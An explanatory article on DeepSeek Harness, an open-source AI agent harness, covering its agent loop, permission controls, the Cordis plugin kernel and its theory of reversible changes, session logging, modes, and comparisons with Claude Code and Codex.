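# DeepSeek Harness as an open-source rival to Claude Code and Codex

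## What is an agent harness, and what did DeepSeek release?

DeepSeek Harness is free, open-source software from DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China. It turns a language model into an agent that can read files, run commands and carry out tasks with many steps on someone's computer. Engineers use "harness" to mean everything in such a product except the model. DeepSeek released it to developers on August 13, 2026. It competes with two better-established products, Claude Code from the American company Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

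### Why a model can't fix a bug by itself

A language model takes in text and returns text. It can write a plausible fix for a broken program, but on its own it can't open the file, save the change, or run the program to check the result. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a model on its own as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it stops after answering one prompt.

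A person can use a model to work on code by pasting a file into a chat window, copying the answer back, running the tests, and pasting in the error message. A harness automates these steps. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file, and the harness carries it out and returns the result.

### One small repair, step by step

DeepSeek's product page shows a small bug fix. A function in `src/label.ts` returns any name it receives unchanged, so a name made only of spaces produces a blank label. The corrected version trims the spaces and returns "Untitled" if nothing remains. The page shows only the finished change, which adds two lines and removes one. An article on Habr, a site for programmers, describes the loop that DeepSeek Harness runs, which on this file would go roughly as follows.

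The user types that blank names are producing empty labels. The harness combines this message with standing instructions, some facts about the folder the agent is working in, and a list of the available tools with the details each one needs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows part of the list that OpenAI's Codex sends. The shell tool in that list, for instance, has fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness then sends the combined text to the model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model on a company's servers.

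The model doesn't have the contents of `label.ts` yet, so it should respond with a tool call such as `read {"file_path": "src/label.ts"}`. The call is still only text, and nothing has accessed the disk.

Before running the call, the harness checks permissions. DeepSeek Harness has separate controls for whether the user must confirm an action (approval) and which files and other resources the action can reach (the sandbox). One built-in preset limits writing to the working folder and asks the user for approval, while another removes both restrictions. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, when a call is refused, Claude Code returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

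If the read succeeds, the harness adds the file's contents to the context, the text the model will receive next time, and writes the call and its result to the session log. It then calls the model again with everything from the first request, plus the tool call and the file's contents. It has to resend the earlier material because the model kept none of it. Bolin points out that in Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation.

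With the function in its context, the model returns an edit. The harness checks permission, changes the file, appends the result and calls the model a third time. A careful model then requests a test run. On the fourth call it replies in plain text that blank names will read "Untitled", and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool call. Anthropic's worked example also has three responses with tool calls and a last one without, but the model there starts by running the tests and finds three failures before opening the code. A user can also cap the number of rounds, and a cap of two in Anthropic's example would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

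The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, even if the bug isn't fixed. Anthropic therefore advises users to supply a check the agent can run, such as a test suite, so that the agent doesn't rely only on its own judgment that the work is finished.

The manuals define "turn" differently. In DeepSeek Harness, a "step" is one model request with its tool calls and results, and a turn is all the steps that follow a user's message. Bolin uses "turn" in much the same way. Anthropic's guide for developers uses it for a single round trip, so the label repair takes one turn by DeepSeek's definition and four by Anthropic's.

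A long job, unlike the label repair, can fill the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle in one call. Every file and test result adds to the context, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, which could use up the window. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Claude Code does something similar, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary.

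### What counts as a harness

DeepSeek summarizes this as Agent = Model + Harness, a formula that LeoDex's *DeepSeek launches Code Harness to rival Claude Code and Codex* reported in May 2026 as the guiding idea of the team building the product. Anthropic draws the same distinction in its glossary, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. But the formula is a thin definition, because it gives no way to tell a harness from other software wrapped around a model.

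de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tried to supply the missing test. The paper, from the Federal Institute of Goiás in Brazil, sets four conditions that a system must meet while it is working on a task:

1. It runs an agent loop, in which the next step depends on what the last one turned up.
2. It has a tool interface through which the model can change something outside itself. Reading alone doesn't qualify.
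3. It manages the context, choosing what goes in and out according to the content of the task. Cutting off the oldest text when space runs out isn't enough.
4. It has at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on tool calls or an automatic test.

De Macedo argues that the four conditions are each necessary and together sufficient. Long-term memory, teams of agents and a user interface are optional. Classic code completion, which suggests the rest of a line as a programmer types, doesn't qualify because it runs no loop and changes nothing in the project on its own. A pipeline that always retrieves, generates and formats in that order doesn't qualify either, because its results can't change the sequence of steps. The conditions also exclude what researchers call an "evaluation harness", an older use of the word. That software runs an agent through a set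 of test tasks and scores the results, but leaves the work on each task to the agent being tested.

Claude Code and Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, both meet the definition. As de Macedo concedes, this is weak evidence for the definition, because the paper's six main examples were chosen for already being harnesses. The third condition also seems hard to apply in practice. Codex shortens its context when the text reaches a certain length, so the trigger depends on size and only the choice of what to keep depends on content. Unlike the paper, Modular's *Agent harnesses* treats the boundaries between a harness, a framework for building agents and a finished product as blurry.

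The paper appeared two months before DeepSeek's software, so it doesn't cover DeepSeek Harness, but its test is easy to apply. The label repair shows the loop, a tool that edits files, and a permission stage that doesn't rely on the model behaving well. One of DeepSeek's sample sessions shows context management. A user asks for a timer, and before starting, the agent loads written instructions for building plugins, the separately installed parts that extend the program. Loading instructions because the task calls for them is the kind of selection de Macedo means. DeepSeek Harness therefore seems to meet all four criteria.

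### DeepSeek, Claude Code and Codex

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Until this year DeepSeek was a model company that published its models for download and sold access to them through its API. In *Harness正式浮出水面，DeepSeek不再只做模型*, an article published the day before the harness was released, 凌 (2026) interpreted the harness as the end of that phase.

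Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming and other work that people can do from a command line. It uses Anthropic's Claude models and runs in a terminal, a desktop app, a code editor or a browser. All of these versions use the same loop.

Codex is OpenAI's name for a family of agents built on one harness. It includes a cloud version, an extension for the editor VS Code, and Codex CLI, which OpenAI launched in April 2025. Codex CLI is open source, so publishing the code doesn't by itself set DeepSeek apart from both rivals.

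A harness and the model it runs are separate, so companies can compete on either one. LeoDex noted that DeepSeek's V4 models already worked inside Claude Code in May 2026, before DeepSeek had its own harness. DeepSeek Harness, in turn, accepts models from many other providers, according to i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable*. A programmer can therefore switch to DeepSeek Harness while still paying for Claude, or keep using Claude Code and pay for DeepSeek's models.

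### From job advertisements to a desktop app

The first public sign came in May 2026, when the DeepSeek engineer Deli Chen advertised two jobs in Beijing on X, one for a product manager and one for an engineer. The product manager needed hands-on experience with Claude Code and Codex, among other tools, which strongly suggested that DeepSeek planned to compete with those two. DeepSeek was still hiring and had announced no launch date, although LeoDex used the word "launching" in its headline.

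Tianyi Cui, who led the team, studied computer science at Zhejiang University and worked for nine years at the trading firm Jane Street before joining DeepSeek in March 2026. 凌 takes the appointment as a sign that DeepSeek saw reliable engineering, more than the model's ability, as the obstacle to useful agents, but one person's CV may be too little evidence for that. In late June, Cui was still complaining online about a staff shortage and describing days full of interviews. On August 1, Cui invited people around the world to apply for closed testing, giving preference to developers who had worked on open-source harnesses.

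The developer preview followed on the evening of August 13. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) reported that it came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code, and that DeepSeek warned of changes that could break compatibility with earlier versions. DeepSeek aimed the release at developers of agent harnesses. The quick way to start it was to install Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, and type a command that opened an interface in the browser. DeepSeek's slogan was "Everything is a plugin", a reference to Cordis, the framework that loads and connects the program's parts.

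The desktop version of DeepSeek Harness leaked before DeepSeek said anything about it, with download links circulating on social media on September 25. 机器之心's *突发：DeepSeek Harness出桌面版了* (2026) reports that the app installed and worked. DeepSeek officially released version 0.2 on September 29, with installers for macOS and Windows, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版正式发布* (2026). DeepSeek now describes the software as a public preview, so it is open to everyone but still unfinished.

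DeepSeek published its first user figures on the evening of November 5, led by 1.54 million daily active users, according to 刘's *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token* (2026). The company repeated the figure in English on X the following Sunday, and Bloomberg reported that announcement in *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026).

Journalists at first disagreed about what the new product competed with. LeoDex named Claude Code and Codex in May, and 凌 compared it with Claude Code the day before release. The day after release, TechNode compared it with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. In August, the comparison with programmers' tools fitted better, since few office workers install Node.js.

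Version 0.2 made the office comparison more reasonable. Users of the app no longer need to set up a programming environment, and when they first open it, it asks whether they mainly want office and research work or coding. They can give it documents, spreadsheets or PDFs and have it analyse data, draw charts or prepare slides, according to 智东西's release-day article *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness桌面端上线，梁文锋开送Token了* (2026). It can also run tasks on a schedule, through a plugin that DeepSeek still labels experimental. In DeepSeek's own example, a user asks for a summary of the week's project notes every Friday at 17:00 Beijing time. The model calls a tool named `schedule_create` with the instruction, weekday and hour, and the harness sets up the job.

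## How does DeepSeek Harness work inside?

DeepSeek Harness consists of a small kernel, Cordis, and a large set of plugins. Cordis loads, connects and removes the plugins, which do everything else. The code that sends requests to a model is a plugin, and so is the agent loop that determines whether to send another. DeepSeek lists models, tools, skills, sessions, sandboxes, storage, loops, scheduling and the user interface as parts that developers can swap. A skill is a set of written instructions for the agent, like the plugin-building guide in the timer example.

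### A program assembled from a configuration

When DeepSeek Harness starts, it reads a configuration and loads the plugins listed there. According to the Habr article, the program builds that list in layers. It starts with an empty list, adds bundles (ready-made groups of plugins with their settings), and then applies patches, which are short files where a user can add or change rows. Later layers override earlier ones, and the command `dsh --profile web --dump-config` prints the resulting configuration.

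The Italian site Noze found in *DeepSeek Harness: plugins, core and capability seams* (2026) that the agent loop takes up four of the 451 lines in the base bundle's file. A patch can do six things to an existing row, such as change its settings or disable it. A developer can therefore replace the loop without editing DeepSeek's source code by writing a plugin that offers the same service, disabling the old row and inserting one for the plugin.

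A plugin can be very short. One of Habr's examples sets its name, declares `tools` as a required service, and registers a new tool with that service. It does this through the context, an object that connects each plugin to the rest of the program.

Swapping parts while the program runs makes this design harder than a fairly ordinary one that reads its configuration only at startup. A plugin that has been running for an hour may have added tools to a list and opened network connections, and other plugins may be using them.

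### Undoing what a plugin did

*A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) sets out the theory behind Cordis. Shi is affiliated with both Peking University and DeepSeek, Zhang with Peking University, and Cui with DeepSeek. The paper divides the problem into two parts. One is "temporal composability", which means that when a plugin is removed, the program reverses every change the plugin made to the shared environment.

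Cordis pairs each change a plugin makes with an inverse that undoes it, and the runtime keeps the inverse until the plugin is unloaded. Most plugin systems instead rely on a cleanup routine that the plugin's author writes separately, so any change the author forgets to undo stays in place.

In the paper's notation, Γ (gamma) stands for all the states the shared environment could be in. An ordinary change is a function from Γ to Γ. A change that Cordis can revert has this type:

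Γ → Γ × (Γ → Γ)

A change takes the current state and returns the new state and a function that restores the previous one. If the change turns state γ into state δ and returns the inverse g, then g must satisfy g(δ) = γ.

Suppose a plugin raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The inverse is to set the limit back to 30, or to 45 if the limit had been 45. The inverse depends on the earlier state, so the change has to produce it when it runs.

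Most plugins make several changes, and Cordis combines the inverses into one function, which the paper calls the accumulator and writes as φ (phi). Say the first change takes γ₀ to γ₁ and has the inverse g₁, and the second takes γ₁ to γ₂ and has the inverse g₂. The accumulator runs g₂ and then g₁:

φ(γ₂) = g₁(g₂(γ₂)) = g₁(γ₁) = γ₀

The reverse order matters because if a plugin opens a connection and then registers a tool that uses it, the tool must be removed before the connection closes. Developers supply inverses only for the elementary changes, and Cordis works out the inverse of any sequence of them.

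This derivation has two weak points. Cordis doesn't check that an inverse works, so a faulty one can leave changes behind. The derivation also assumes that nothing else changes the environment in the meantime, but in a real program other plugins do. Shi and colleagues therefore require the changes of different plugins to be independent, which roughly means that their order makes no difference that a plugin could observe. Two plugins that each add a tool to a list meet this requirement, because removing one tool leaves the other in place. Suppose instead that one plugin raises the time limit from 30 to 60 and a second raises it from 60 to 90. If the first plugin leaves, its inverse sets the limit to 30 and wipes out the second plugin's change. Whoever writes the shared service has to design it to prevent such clashes, and Cordis doesn't check that either.

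### Switching plugins on and off

The other half of the theory, "spatial composability", covers dependencies between plugins. Each plugin declares the services it requires. Cordis starts the plugin when all of them are available and stops it when one disappears.

Here the paper uses σ (sigma) for the table of services currently available and d for the set of services that a plugin declares. The plugin can run when

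σ ⊨ d, meaning that every k in d has an entry in σ

Whenever the table changes, Cordis checks whether each plugin's condition was true before the change and whether it is true now. If the condition has become true, the change is "activating" and the plugin starts. If it has become false, the change is "deactivating" and Cordis runs the plugin's accumulator. Any other change is "neutral". For example, a plugin that needs `tools` and `search` waits while only `tools` is present, starts when `search` is added, and is unaffected if a database is added later.

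One benefit is that whoever writes the configuration doesn't need to put the plugins in the right order. But two plugins that need each other will never start. The program can detect this circular dependency from the declarations alone and report it at loading time. Splitting the two plugins into smaller ones fixes the problem, but for a group of plugins that all interact, the number of connecting pieces can grow with the square of the group's size.

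The condition doesn't detect when one plugin replaces another as the supplier of a service, because a service called `search` might be available both before and after the change. Cordis therefore also records which plugin supplied each service, using an identifier that it never reuses, and restarts the dependent plugins when the supplier changes.

Cordis matches services by name only. It treats two unrelated plugins as interchangeable if both call their service `search`, and it still accepts a plugin that has changed how its service works. To catch such changes, Cordis relies on npm, the package manager for JavaScript, to reject incompatible versions at installation, which works only if plugin authors number their versions properly. That seems a weakness in a preview whose interfaces keep changing. Developers at Rotifer, an outside project that wanted to extend DeepSeek Harness, saw it go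 through several release candidates and renumber its versions within days. They concluded that a plugin written against those interfaces would need maintenance just as often.

### Replacing a search tool during a session

Suppose an agent searches the web through Tavily, a search service, and the user switches to Brave Search in the middle of a session. A Tavily plugin supplies the service `search`, and a second plugin uses that service to offer the model a tool called `web_search`. These names are only for illustration, but Habr describes the same division for file access, where one plugin reaches the files and another provides the tools that the model sees. Under the procedure in the paper, the switch would go like this:

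1. Cordis marks the Tavily plugin as unloading. The plugin no longer counts as a supplier of `search`, although its connections are still open.
2. Cordis pauses the `web_search` plugin, whose condition is now false, and undoes its changes. The tool disappears from the list that the model receives. During this cleanup the plugin can still reach the Tavily service, for example to hand back a connection.
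3. When every plugin that relied on Tavily has stopped, Cordis undoes the Tavily plugin's own changes, the latest first. It closes the connections and deletes the entry for `search`.
4. Cordis loads the Brave plugin. Once that is ready, `search` is available again and Cordis restarts the `web_search` plugin from the beginning with the new supplier.

The rest of the program keeps running. The agent loop depends on the service that manages the tools but not on any particular tool, so it doesn't need to restart. If the harness sent the model a request between the second step and the last, the model would presumably have no search tool for that call.

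Cordis normally allows one supplier per service name, so a developer must remove the old supplier before adding the new one, which leaves a gap. A developer can avoid the gap with what the paper calls a broker, a central search service that stays loaded while the Tavily and Brave plugins both register with it. The broker can then shift requests to Brave gradually, and Tavily is removed after it finishes its last request.

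Some effects of using Tavily remain after the switch. Cordis can undo changes only to things that the program alone controls. It can close a connection, but it can't recall a query that has already reached Tavily's servers or undo changes to a file that other programs read. Developers can sometimes compensate, for instance by deleting a file or refunding a payment, but Shi and colleagues note that their proofs don't automatically extend to such repairs. The switch also discards anything the old plugins kept in their own memory, such as saved search results, unless the plugins' developers stored it in a service that keeps running after the plugins are removed.

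Cordis also has a safeguard for developers who edit a plugin's source code while the program runs. If the new version fails to load, perhaps because of a typo, Cordis restores the previous version of every plugin it was replacing. The safeguard would not catch a new version that loads properly but returns useless search results.

### Why not simply restart?

Shi and colleagues use Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, to show how other software handles removal. The editor runs all its extensions in one process. A user can install an extension while the editor is open, but the process cannot unload a single extension's code, so removing one requires restarting the process and every other extension in it. Themes, keyboard shortcuts and text snippets contain no code and can be removed without a restart. On June 9, 2026, the researchers found that 87 of the 100 most installed extensions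 contained code.

They also found that only 7 of the 100 extensions declared a dependency on another extension that wasn't built into the editor. They attribute this to the editor's design, which gives extensions fixed places to attach to the editor but no checked way to use one another.

The figure of 87 shows how widespread the limitation is, but not how much trouble it causes. Few people remove extensions often, and a restart may be a minor inconvenience. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* (2026), an independent reading of the source code, makes this objection about agents. It looks for an everyday case in which swapping parts live has a decisive advantage and doesn't find one. Changing the search service in Codex means editing two lines and restarting, which takes two or three seconds. Live swapping is worthwhile only for a part that holds information in memory from one turn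 to the next and doesn't save it in the session log. The component that chooses which context to keep was almost the only example.

The paper justifies Cordis with the example of an agent that rewrites its own harness. If the agent does this all day, each restart clears the program's memory and interrupts unfinished tasks. A bad change could even disable the process needed to repair it. The case for Cordis therefore depends heavily on whether people want agents to modify themselves this often, since someone who changes a search provider twice a year gains very little from it.

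### The session log

Cordis removes a plugin's traces, but the session log is a permanent, append-only history, so the harness adds new entries without changing earlier ones. The log contains the system prompts, the model's reasoning, tool calls and results, the scheduling of subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), and any text the harness inserted into the context. After the switch from Tavily to Brave, for example, the Tavily results would still be in the log.

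According to Habr, the governing rule in DeepSeek Harness is "Model-visible means logged". The program builds the model's history from its log, so a developer should be able to reconstruct any request from it. Many other programs keep a separate log for troubleshooting.

Resuming, forking, searching and replaying a session all use this same sequence of events, so none of them needs a separate record that could become inconsistent with the others. To resume an old session, the harness rebuilds the conversation from the log. Forking starts a second session from a shared history, which lets a user try two different repairs for the same bug. Search finds earlier events, and replay goes through them again in order.

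Developers can inspect the log in DeepSeek's Trajectory view. DeepSeek's product page shows a session in which the agent prints a phrase, reads two files and summarizes them. Clicking on the first tool call shows its input, result and duration (34 milliseconds). If an agent edits the wrong file, a developer can look for the instruction or search result that led to the mistake.

Forking the log from a point before an edit restores the model's earlier history, but doesn't by itself restore the old version of the file. The log contains the text of any files the agent read, which makes it sensitive.

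### The four modes

A mode is a preset combination of plugins that the user picks for a session. DeepSeek supplies four.

Standard mode has the full set of tools and suits ordinary work. In code mode, the model writes a short program that carries out several rounds of tool calls. For example, to find which of forty files mention a function, it could write one loop that opens them all and returns only the names of those that match. That should reduce requests to the model and leave more room in the context window, but one mistake in the loop can affect all forty files.

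Minimal mode is for comparing models. DeepakNess' *Trying the New DeepSeek Harness* describes it as having just two tools, a shell that stays open between commands and a file editor. It has no search, skills, subagents or planning. The setup is this bare because the harness affects the results. Agentpedia, a guide to agent software, points out that a plugin can change how an agent behaves even though the model is the same. Having only two tools reduces the harness's effect on the score, but it also makes the score a worse predictor of how the model would do in standard mode.

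Creator mode adds tools for changing the harness itself. The agent can inspect the running program, test plugins in memory and save a combination as a new mode. DeepSeek demonstrated this with the Pomodoro timer, a countdown for alternating work and breaks. The agent examined the interface to find where a floating window could go. It wrote 35 lines of package information and 638 lines of code, installed the plugin, corrected a few lines and checked that the plugin worked. This took 5 minutes and 24 seconds.

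The demonstration shows an agent extending its own harness without a restart. But DeepSeek chose the example, and a timer in a floating window is an easy case because it doesn't affect how the agent works. Letting an agent rewrite its own loop would be much riskier.

Outside developers can also add modes. According to the package listing for *dsh-rlm-mode* on Socket, a software security company's site, the plugin gives each session its own Python process. The agent can call its tools from this process, which stays open throughout the session.

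### Is everything really a plugin?

The project's documentation gives some reason to doubt the slogan. On August 16, Noze read a table there that assigns a role to each of 56 services. The table labels 26 of them "seams", the project's word for places where it intends developers to substitute their own parts. It labels 29 "core" and the remaining one, the agent loop, "bundle".

Fewer than half of the services are official extension points. The core group includes the session log, the agent registry and the tool registry. Yet DeepSeek's launch page lists sessions and tools among the capabilities anyone can swap, and i-SCOOP quotes the phrase "no privileged core to patch" from the documentation.

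These statements are compatible if "plugin" describes how DeepSeek built the program. The session log loads through Cordis like everything else, and a determined developer could write a replacement that offers the same service. "Core" would then mean that DeepSeek doesn't expect anyone to replace the log and may not make it easy. Many other parts depend on the log, so a replacement would have to reproduce its behaviour closely. Replacing the services marked as seams is a practical option. The one that connects to language models already had several implementations in the code that Noze examined.

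The agent loop is the most interesting case because changing it changes the kind of agent. DeepSeek's product page lists it as an official plugin, and the *Deep Dive* article confirms from the code that it is an ordinary plugin, so the slogan is accurate on this point. A developer could, for example, replace it with a loop that coordinates several agents.

Cordis, which DeepSeek calls a kernel, is the clear exception. No plugin can replace it, because it loads the plugins. A more accurate slogan would be that everything above Cordis is a plugin and that DeepSeek has prepared about half of it for replacement. That proportion may have changed, because Noze's count comes from the third day of the developer preview, and DeepSeek said then that the core plugins would continue to evolve.

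### How well tested is Cordis?

Cordis is older than DeepSeek Harness. The main evidence that it works comes from Koishi, an open-source framework for building chatbots, which has gathered more than 4,000 community plugins over four years. Some plugins connect a bot to a messaging service, some connect it to a database, and others add features that rely on both. An administrator can turn off one plugin from a web console while the bot keeps running. When someone switches the database, only the plugins that depend on it restart.

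Koishi is good evidence because its plugins come from many authors who mostly don't coordinate with one another. A design that worked only when one careful team wrote all the parts would probably have failed there. The *Deep Dive* article offers some independent support. Its author first suspected that the paper was theory with no use in engineering, but was convinced by the code, which handles difficult cases such as two plugins unloading at once or a cleanup step failing halfway.

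Shi and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. It comes from one community and one programming language. They didn't compare Cordis with any alternative, or measure how much it slows a program down or whether it saves developers time. Koishi runs on version 3 of Cordis, while the paper describes version 4, which has a redesigned loader and revised rules for changes and dependencies. The basic model is the same, but the four years of use aren't evidence that the new parts work.

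DeepSeek Harness could eventually provide a larger test of how cleanly plugins load and unload. DeepSeek counted about 35,000 third-party plugins in November, according to the product directory Amplifying, but that count doesn't measure how cleanly they do so.

Cordis seems best suited to agents that change their own harness, but the evidence for this use is the thinnest. Shi and colleagues list it as a direction for future validation. They want to test whether Cordis still cleans up completely when an agent replaces parts rapidly, and whether dependencies stay in order when they change constantly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes DeepSeek Harness as a concrete prototype of an agent whose parts can change while it runs, and suggests keeping a small, stable kernel with changeable plugins around it. Cordis and its plugins are already structured roughly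 this way.

Cordis can remove a bad plugin, but even if its cleanup were perfect, something else would have to identify the plugin as bad. *HookEvo* (2026), a framework for agents that revise their own plugins, tests each proposed edit on a copy of the harness. It checks that the code is valid, runs the copy on tasks and compares it with the original to determine which to keep. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, argue that one round of testing isn't enough, because tasks and evaluation methods change over time. They call for continual validation and for independent safeguards on what an agent may learn, which privileges it has and which consequential actions it can take.

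## How does it differ from Claude Code and Codex?

i-SCOOP found that DeepSeek Harness covers the essentials of Claude Code and Codex, from editing files to handing work to subagents. The three products look much alike to most programmers, who will never ask an agent to rewrite its own harness. They differ more in who can change the software and how much it can do away from the user's computer.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Code and Codex in detail. The researchers read the source code of eleven agent harnesses, about four million lines, in the versions current in July 2026. They describe how each one works but don't rank them. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so they used a copy that had circulated. DeepSeek Harness came out a month after the versions they studied and isn't among the eleven. Its column in the table relies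 on DeepSeek's documentation and on outsiders who read the code or tried the program.

| | DeepSeek Harness | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | Proprietary | Open source (Codex CLI) |
| Choice of models | Nearly 40 providers, plus custom ones | Claude; DeepSeek's V4 models also work | OpenAI's models; DeepSeek's V4 models also work |
| What outsiders can replace | Almost everything above Cordis, including the agent loop | Nothing in the core | Anything, by maintaining their own copy of the code |
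| How extensions work | Plugins that become part of the program | About 30 hooks, plus skills, plugins and MCP | Hooks with Claude Code's names, plus plugins from marketplaces |
| Safety limits | Operating-system sandbox, user approval, an experimental automatic reviewer | Permission checks, two classifiers, an operating-system sandbox that the user turns on | Policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, an operating-system sandbox |
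| Subagents | Six interchangeable providers, including Claude Code and Codex | Agents built from further agents, with hundreds in parallel | Subagents, plus separate tasks in the cloud |
| Where it runs | Desktop app, local web page, command line | Terminal, code editors, desktop, browser, phone, Slack, Anthropic's servers | A similar range, plus OpenAI's servers and GitHub Actions |

### Three kinds of openness

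"Open source" in the headlines refers to the harness's code. A user also needs a model, whose weights (trained parameters) the developer may publish, and usually a hosted service to run it. A company can open any of these and keep the others closed.

DeepSeek releases the harness under the MIT licence, which its product page still listed after the desktop release. Noze found one exception in the repository, a small program that starts the Linux sandbox and has a similarly permissive BSD licence. Claude Code is proprietary. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) groups it with commercial agents whose makers don't disclose their implementation, and lists Codex as open source. Being open source therefore distinguishes the harness from Claude Code, the rival named in OODA Loop's headline *DeepSeek Harness launches as open source rival to Claude Code*, but not from Codex.

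Published code can still be hard to use. Valente points out that Codex and similar projects have grown large and complex, and that their documentation mostly covers installation and use. In response, Valente wrote Ark, a 1,471-line teaching agent with an 18-line main loop. DeepSeek partly addresses this problem by listing its intended extension points, so developers can see where to make changes before reading the code. Anyone can copy and modify the program, but DeepSeek doesn't accept outside changes to its main repository. According to i-SCOOP, the company directs would-be contributors to a discussion forum and encourages them to build plugins.

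DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* complicates the licence question because it forbids using the software "or its derivatives" for military purposes, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and several other activities. The MIT licence contains no such restrictions, and the usual definition of open source rules out licences that ban particular uses. The licence would let a defence contractor use the code for military purposes, but the policy would forbid it. It's unclear whether DeepSeek could enforce the policy against someone who relied only on the licence.

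DeepSeek differs more clearly from both rivals in publishing its model weights, which lets other companies run the same models. DeepInfra, for example, sells access to V4-Pro and V4-Flash from data centres in the United States. *DeepSeek Harness Review* (Fidanov, 2026), a post on DeepInfra's blog, describes this arrangement. A team can use DeepSeek's models through DeepInfra without sending source code to DeepSeek. This isn't possible with Claude or with the GPT models that OpenAI offers in Codex, because their weights aren't available for download. Codex CLI is open source, but it normally runs these GPT models.

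DeepSeek's hosted service is no more open than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Its API runs on DeepSeek's servers, which outsiders can't inspect. At launch, the harness prompted new users for a DeepSeek API key, and web search didn't work without one. Someone who installs the open-source harness and keeps the default settings therefore depends on a closed service.

A user can avoid that by running the model locally too, but the harness doesn't run models itself. Noze searched the repository for the names of five common tools and formats for running models locally and found none. The user has to set up a separate server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and give the harness the server's address. i-SCOOP mentions an early tester who did this on a machine with several graphics processors.

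### Running one company's model in another's harness

APPSO, a Chinese technology outlet that took part in the closed test, counted nearly 40 model providers in DeepSeek Harness's catalogue, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Kimi. 华尔街见闻 published APPSO's account in August as *DeepSeek Harness 来了，它不想做下一个Codex* ("DeepSeek Harness is here, and it doesn't want to be the next Codex").

Adding a provider that isn't in the catalogue is harder than it looks on the settings page. According to Fidanov, the harness chooses a request format based on the provider's web address. If it doesn't recognise the address, it uses OpenAI's format, and many services reject some part of that format. Every request can then fail even though the user's key is valid and the address works. Sometimes the error is harder to notice. In an Atlas Cloud test that Fidanov cites, a run took 422 seconds instead of 153 because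 the harness sent the reasoning settings in the wrong format for the model.

DeepSeek's V4 models already worked inside Claude Code in May, although Fidanov's comparison lists Claude Code as "Anthropic only", which describes what Anthropic offers. The models also work in Codex. OODA Loop reports that the official version of V4-Pro, launched the same day as DeepSeek's harness, supports the request format Codex uses, which makes the model easier to use there.

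A programmer who wants to use Claude or GPT inside DeepSeek Harness can enter an API key from Anthropic or OpenAI and pay for each use. Many programmers already pay for a monthly subscription and would rather use that. For them, an optional plugin launches Claude Code as a subagent, using their existing login and settings. Fidanov found that DeepSeek Harness neither copies those settings nor creates a login of its own. A similar plugin does the same for Codex.

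Socket's *dsh-claude-code* describes an outside developer's plugin that also passes tasks to a local Claude Code subscription. The developer says this use is compliant because the plugin runs Anthropic's official program and never extracts the token that proves the user has logged in. The distinction is sensible, since another harness could use the token to send its own requests to Claude and charge them to the subscription. But Anthropic decides what its subscriptions cover. Anthropic and OpenAI may not permit every use of these plugins, even though they work, so anyone who plans to depend on one should check the current subscription terms first. Paying through an API key is safer.

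### What outsiders can change

Claude Code is closed source, so customers can't inspect or replace its core, but they can extend it. Varshisth (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness vs Claude Code in 2026*, calls it the most programmable coding agent on the market and counts about 30 hooks. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed moment, such as just before each tool call. A company could use one to block any command that deletes files. Claude Code also accepts skills, plugins and tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

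Codex also has hooks. Barbaste and colleagues call its plugin marketplaces the most developed distribution system of this kind that they found. Plugins let Codex control the Chrome browser or work with the note-taking service Notion, for example. To change the agent loop, a developer has to edit the source of Codex CLI and keep merging OpenAI's updates into the modified copy.

In DeepSeek Harness, the same change takes a plugin and a few lines of configuration. APPSO gives the example of a headline-writing plugin, which in an ordinary agent adds a button or a command. In DeepSeek Harness, the plugin could also replace the agent's standing instructions, add a headline tool that the model can choose to call, store the writer's preferences, add a panel to the interface and restrict which files the agent may use.

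A more practical example is a plugin from the infrastructure company NodeOps, which replaces the parts of DeepSeek Harness that access files and start programs. The agent then works in a sandbox on NodeOps' servers, and the existing tools for editing files and running commands need no changes. The plugin has to replace both parts because programs running in the sandbox must be able to find the files the agent writes. A Claude Code user could get a similar result by running all of Claude Code on a remote machine. This is cruder, but it doesn't require writing a plugin for interfaces that are still changing.

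DeepSeek Harness can also run several agents with different tools at once, because the user picks a mode for each session. According to APPSO, one running copy of the program can include a writing agent, a coding agent and a research agent, none of which has access to the others' tools.

Fidanov claims that changes like these need only configuration in DeepSeek Harness and "a fork anywhere else" (a separately maintained copy of the code). This is roughly true of Codex, and Claude Code doesn't even allow a fork. But Fidanov overlooks Pi, an open-source agent that Barbaste and colleagues say treats everything as an extension. APPSO considers Pi the closest match because its extensions can rewrite tools, model requests and the terminal interface. It says Pi lets people extend one coding agent as they like, while DeepSeek Harness lets plugins recombine the entire product, which seems to be a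 difference of degree.

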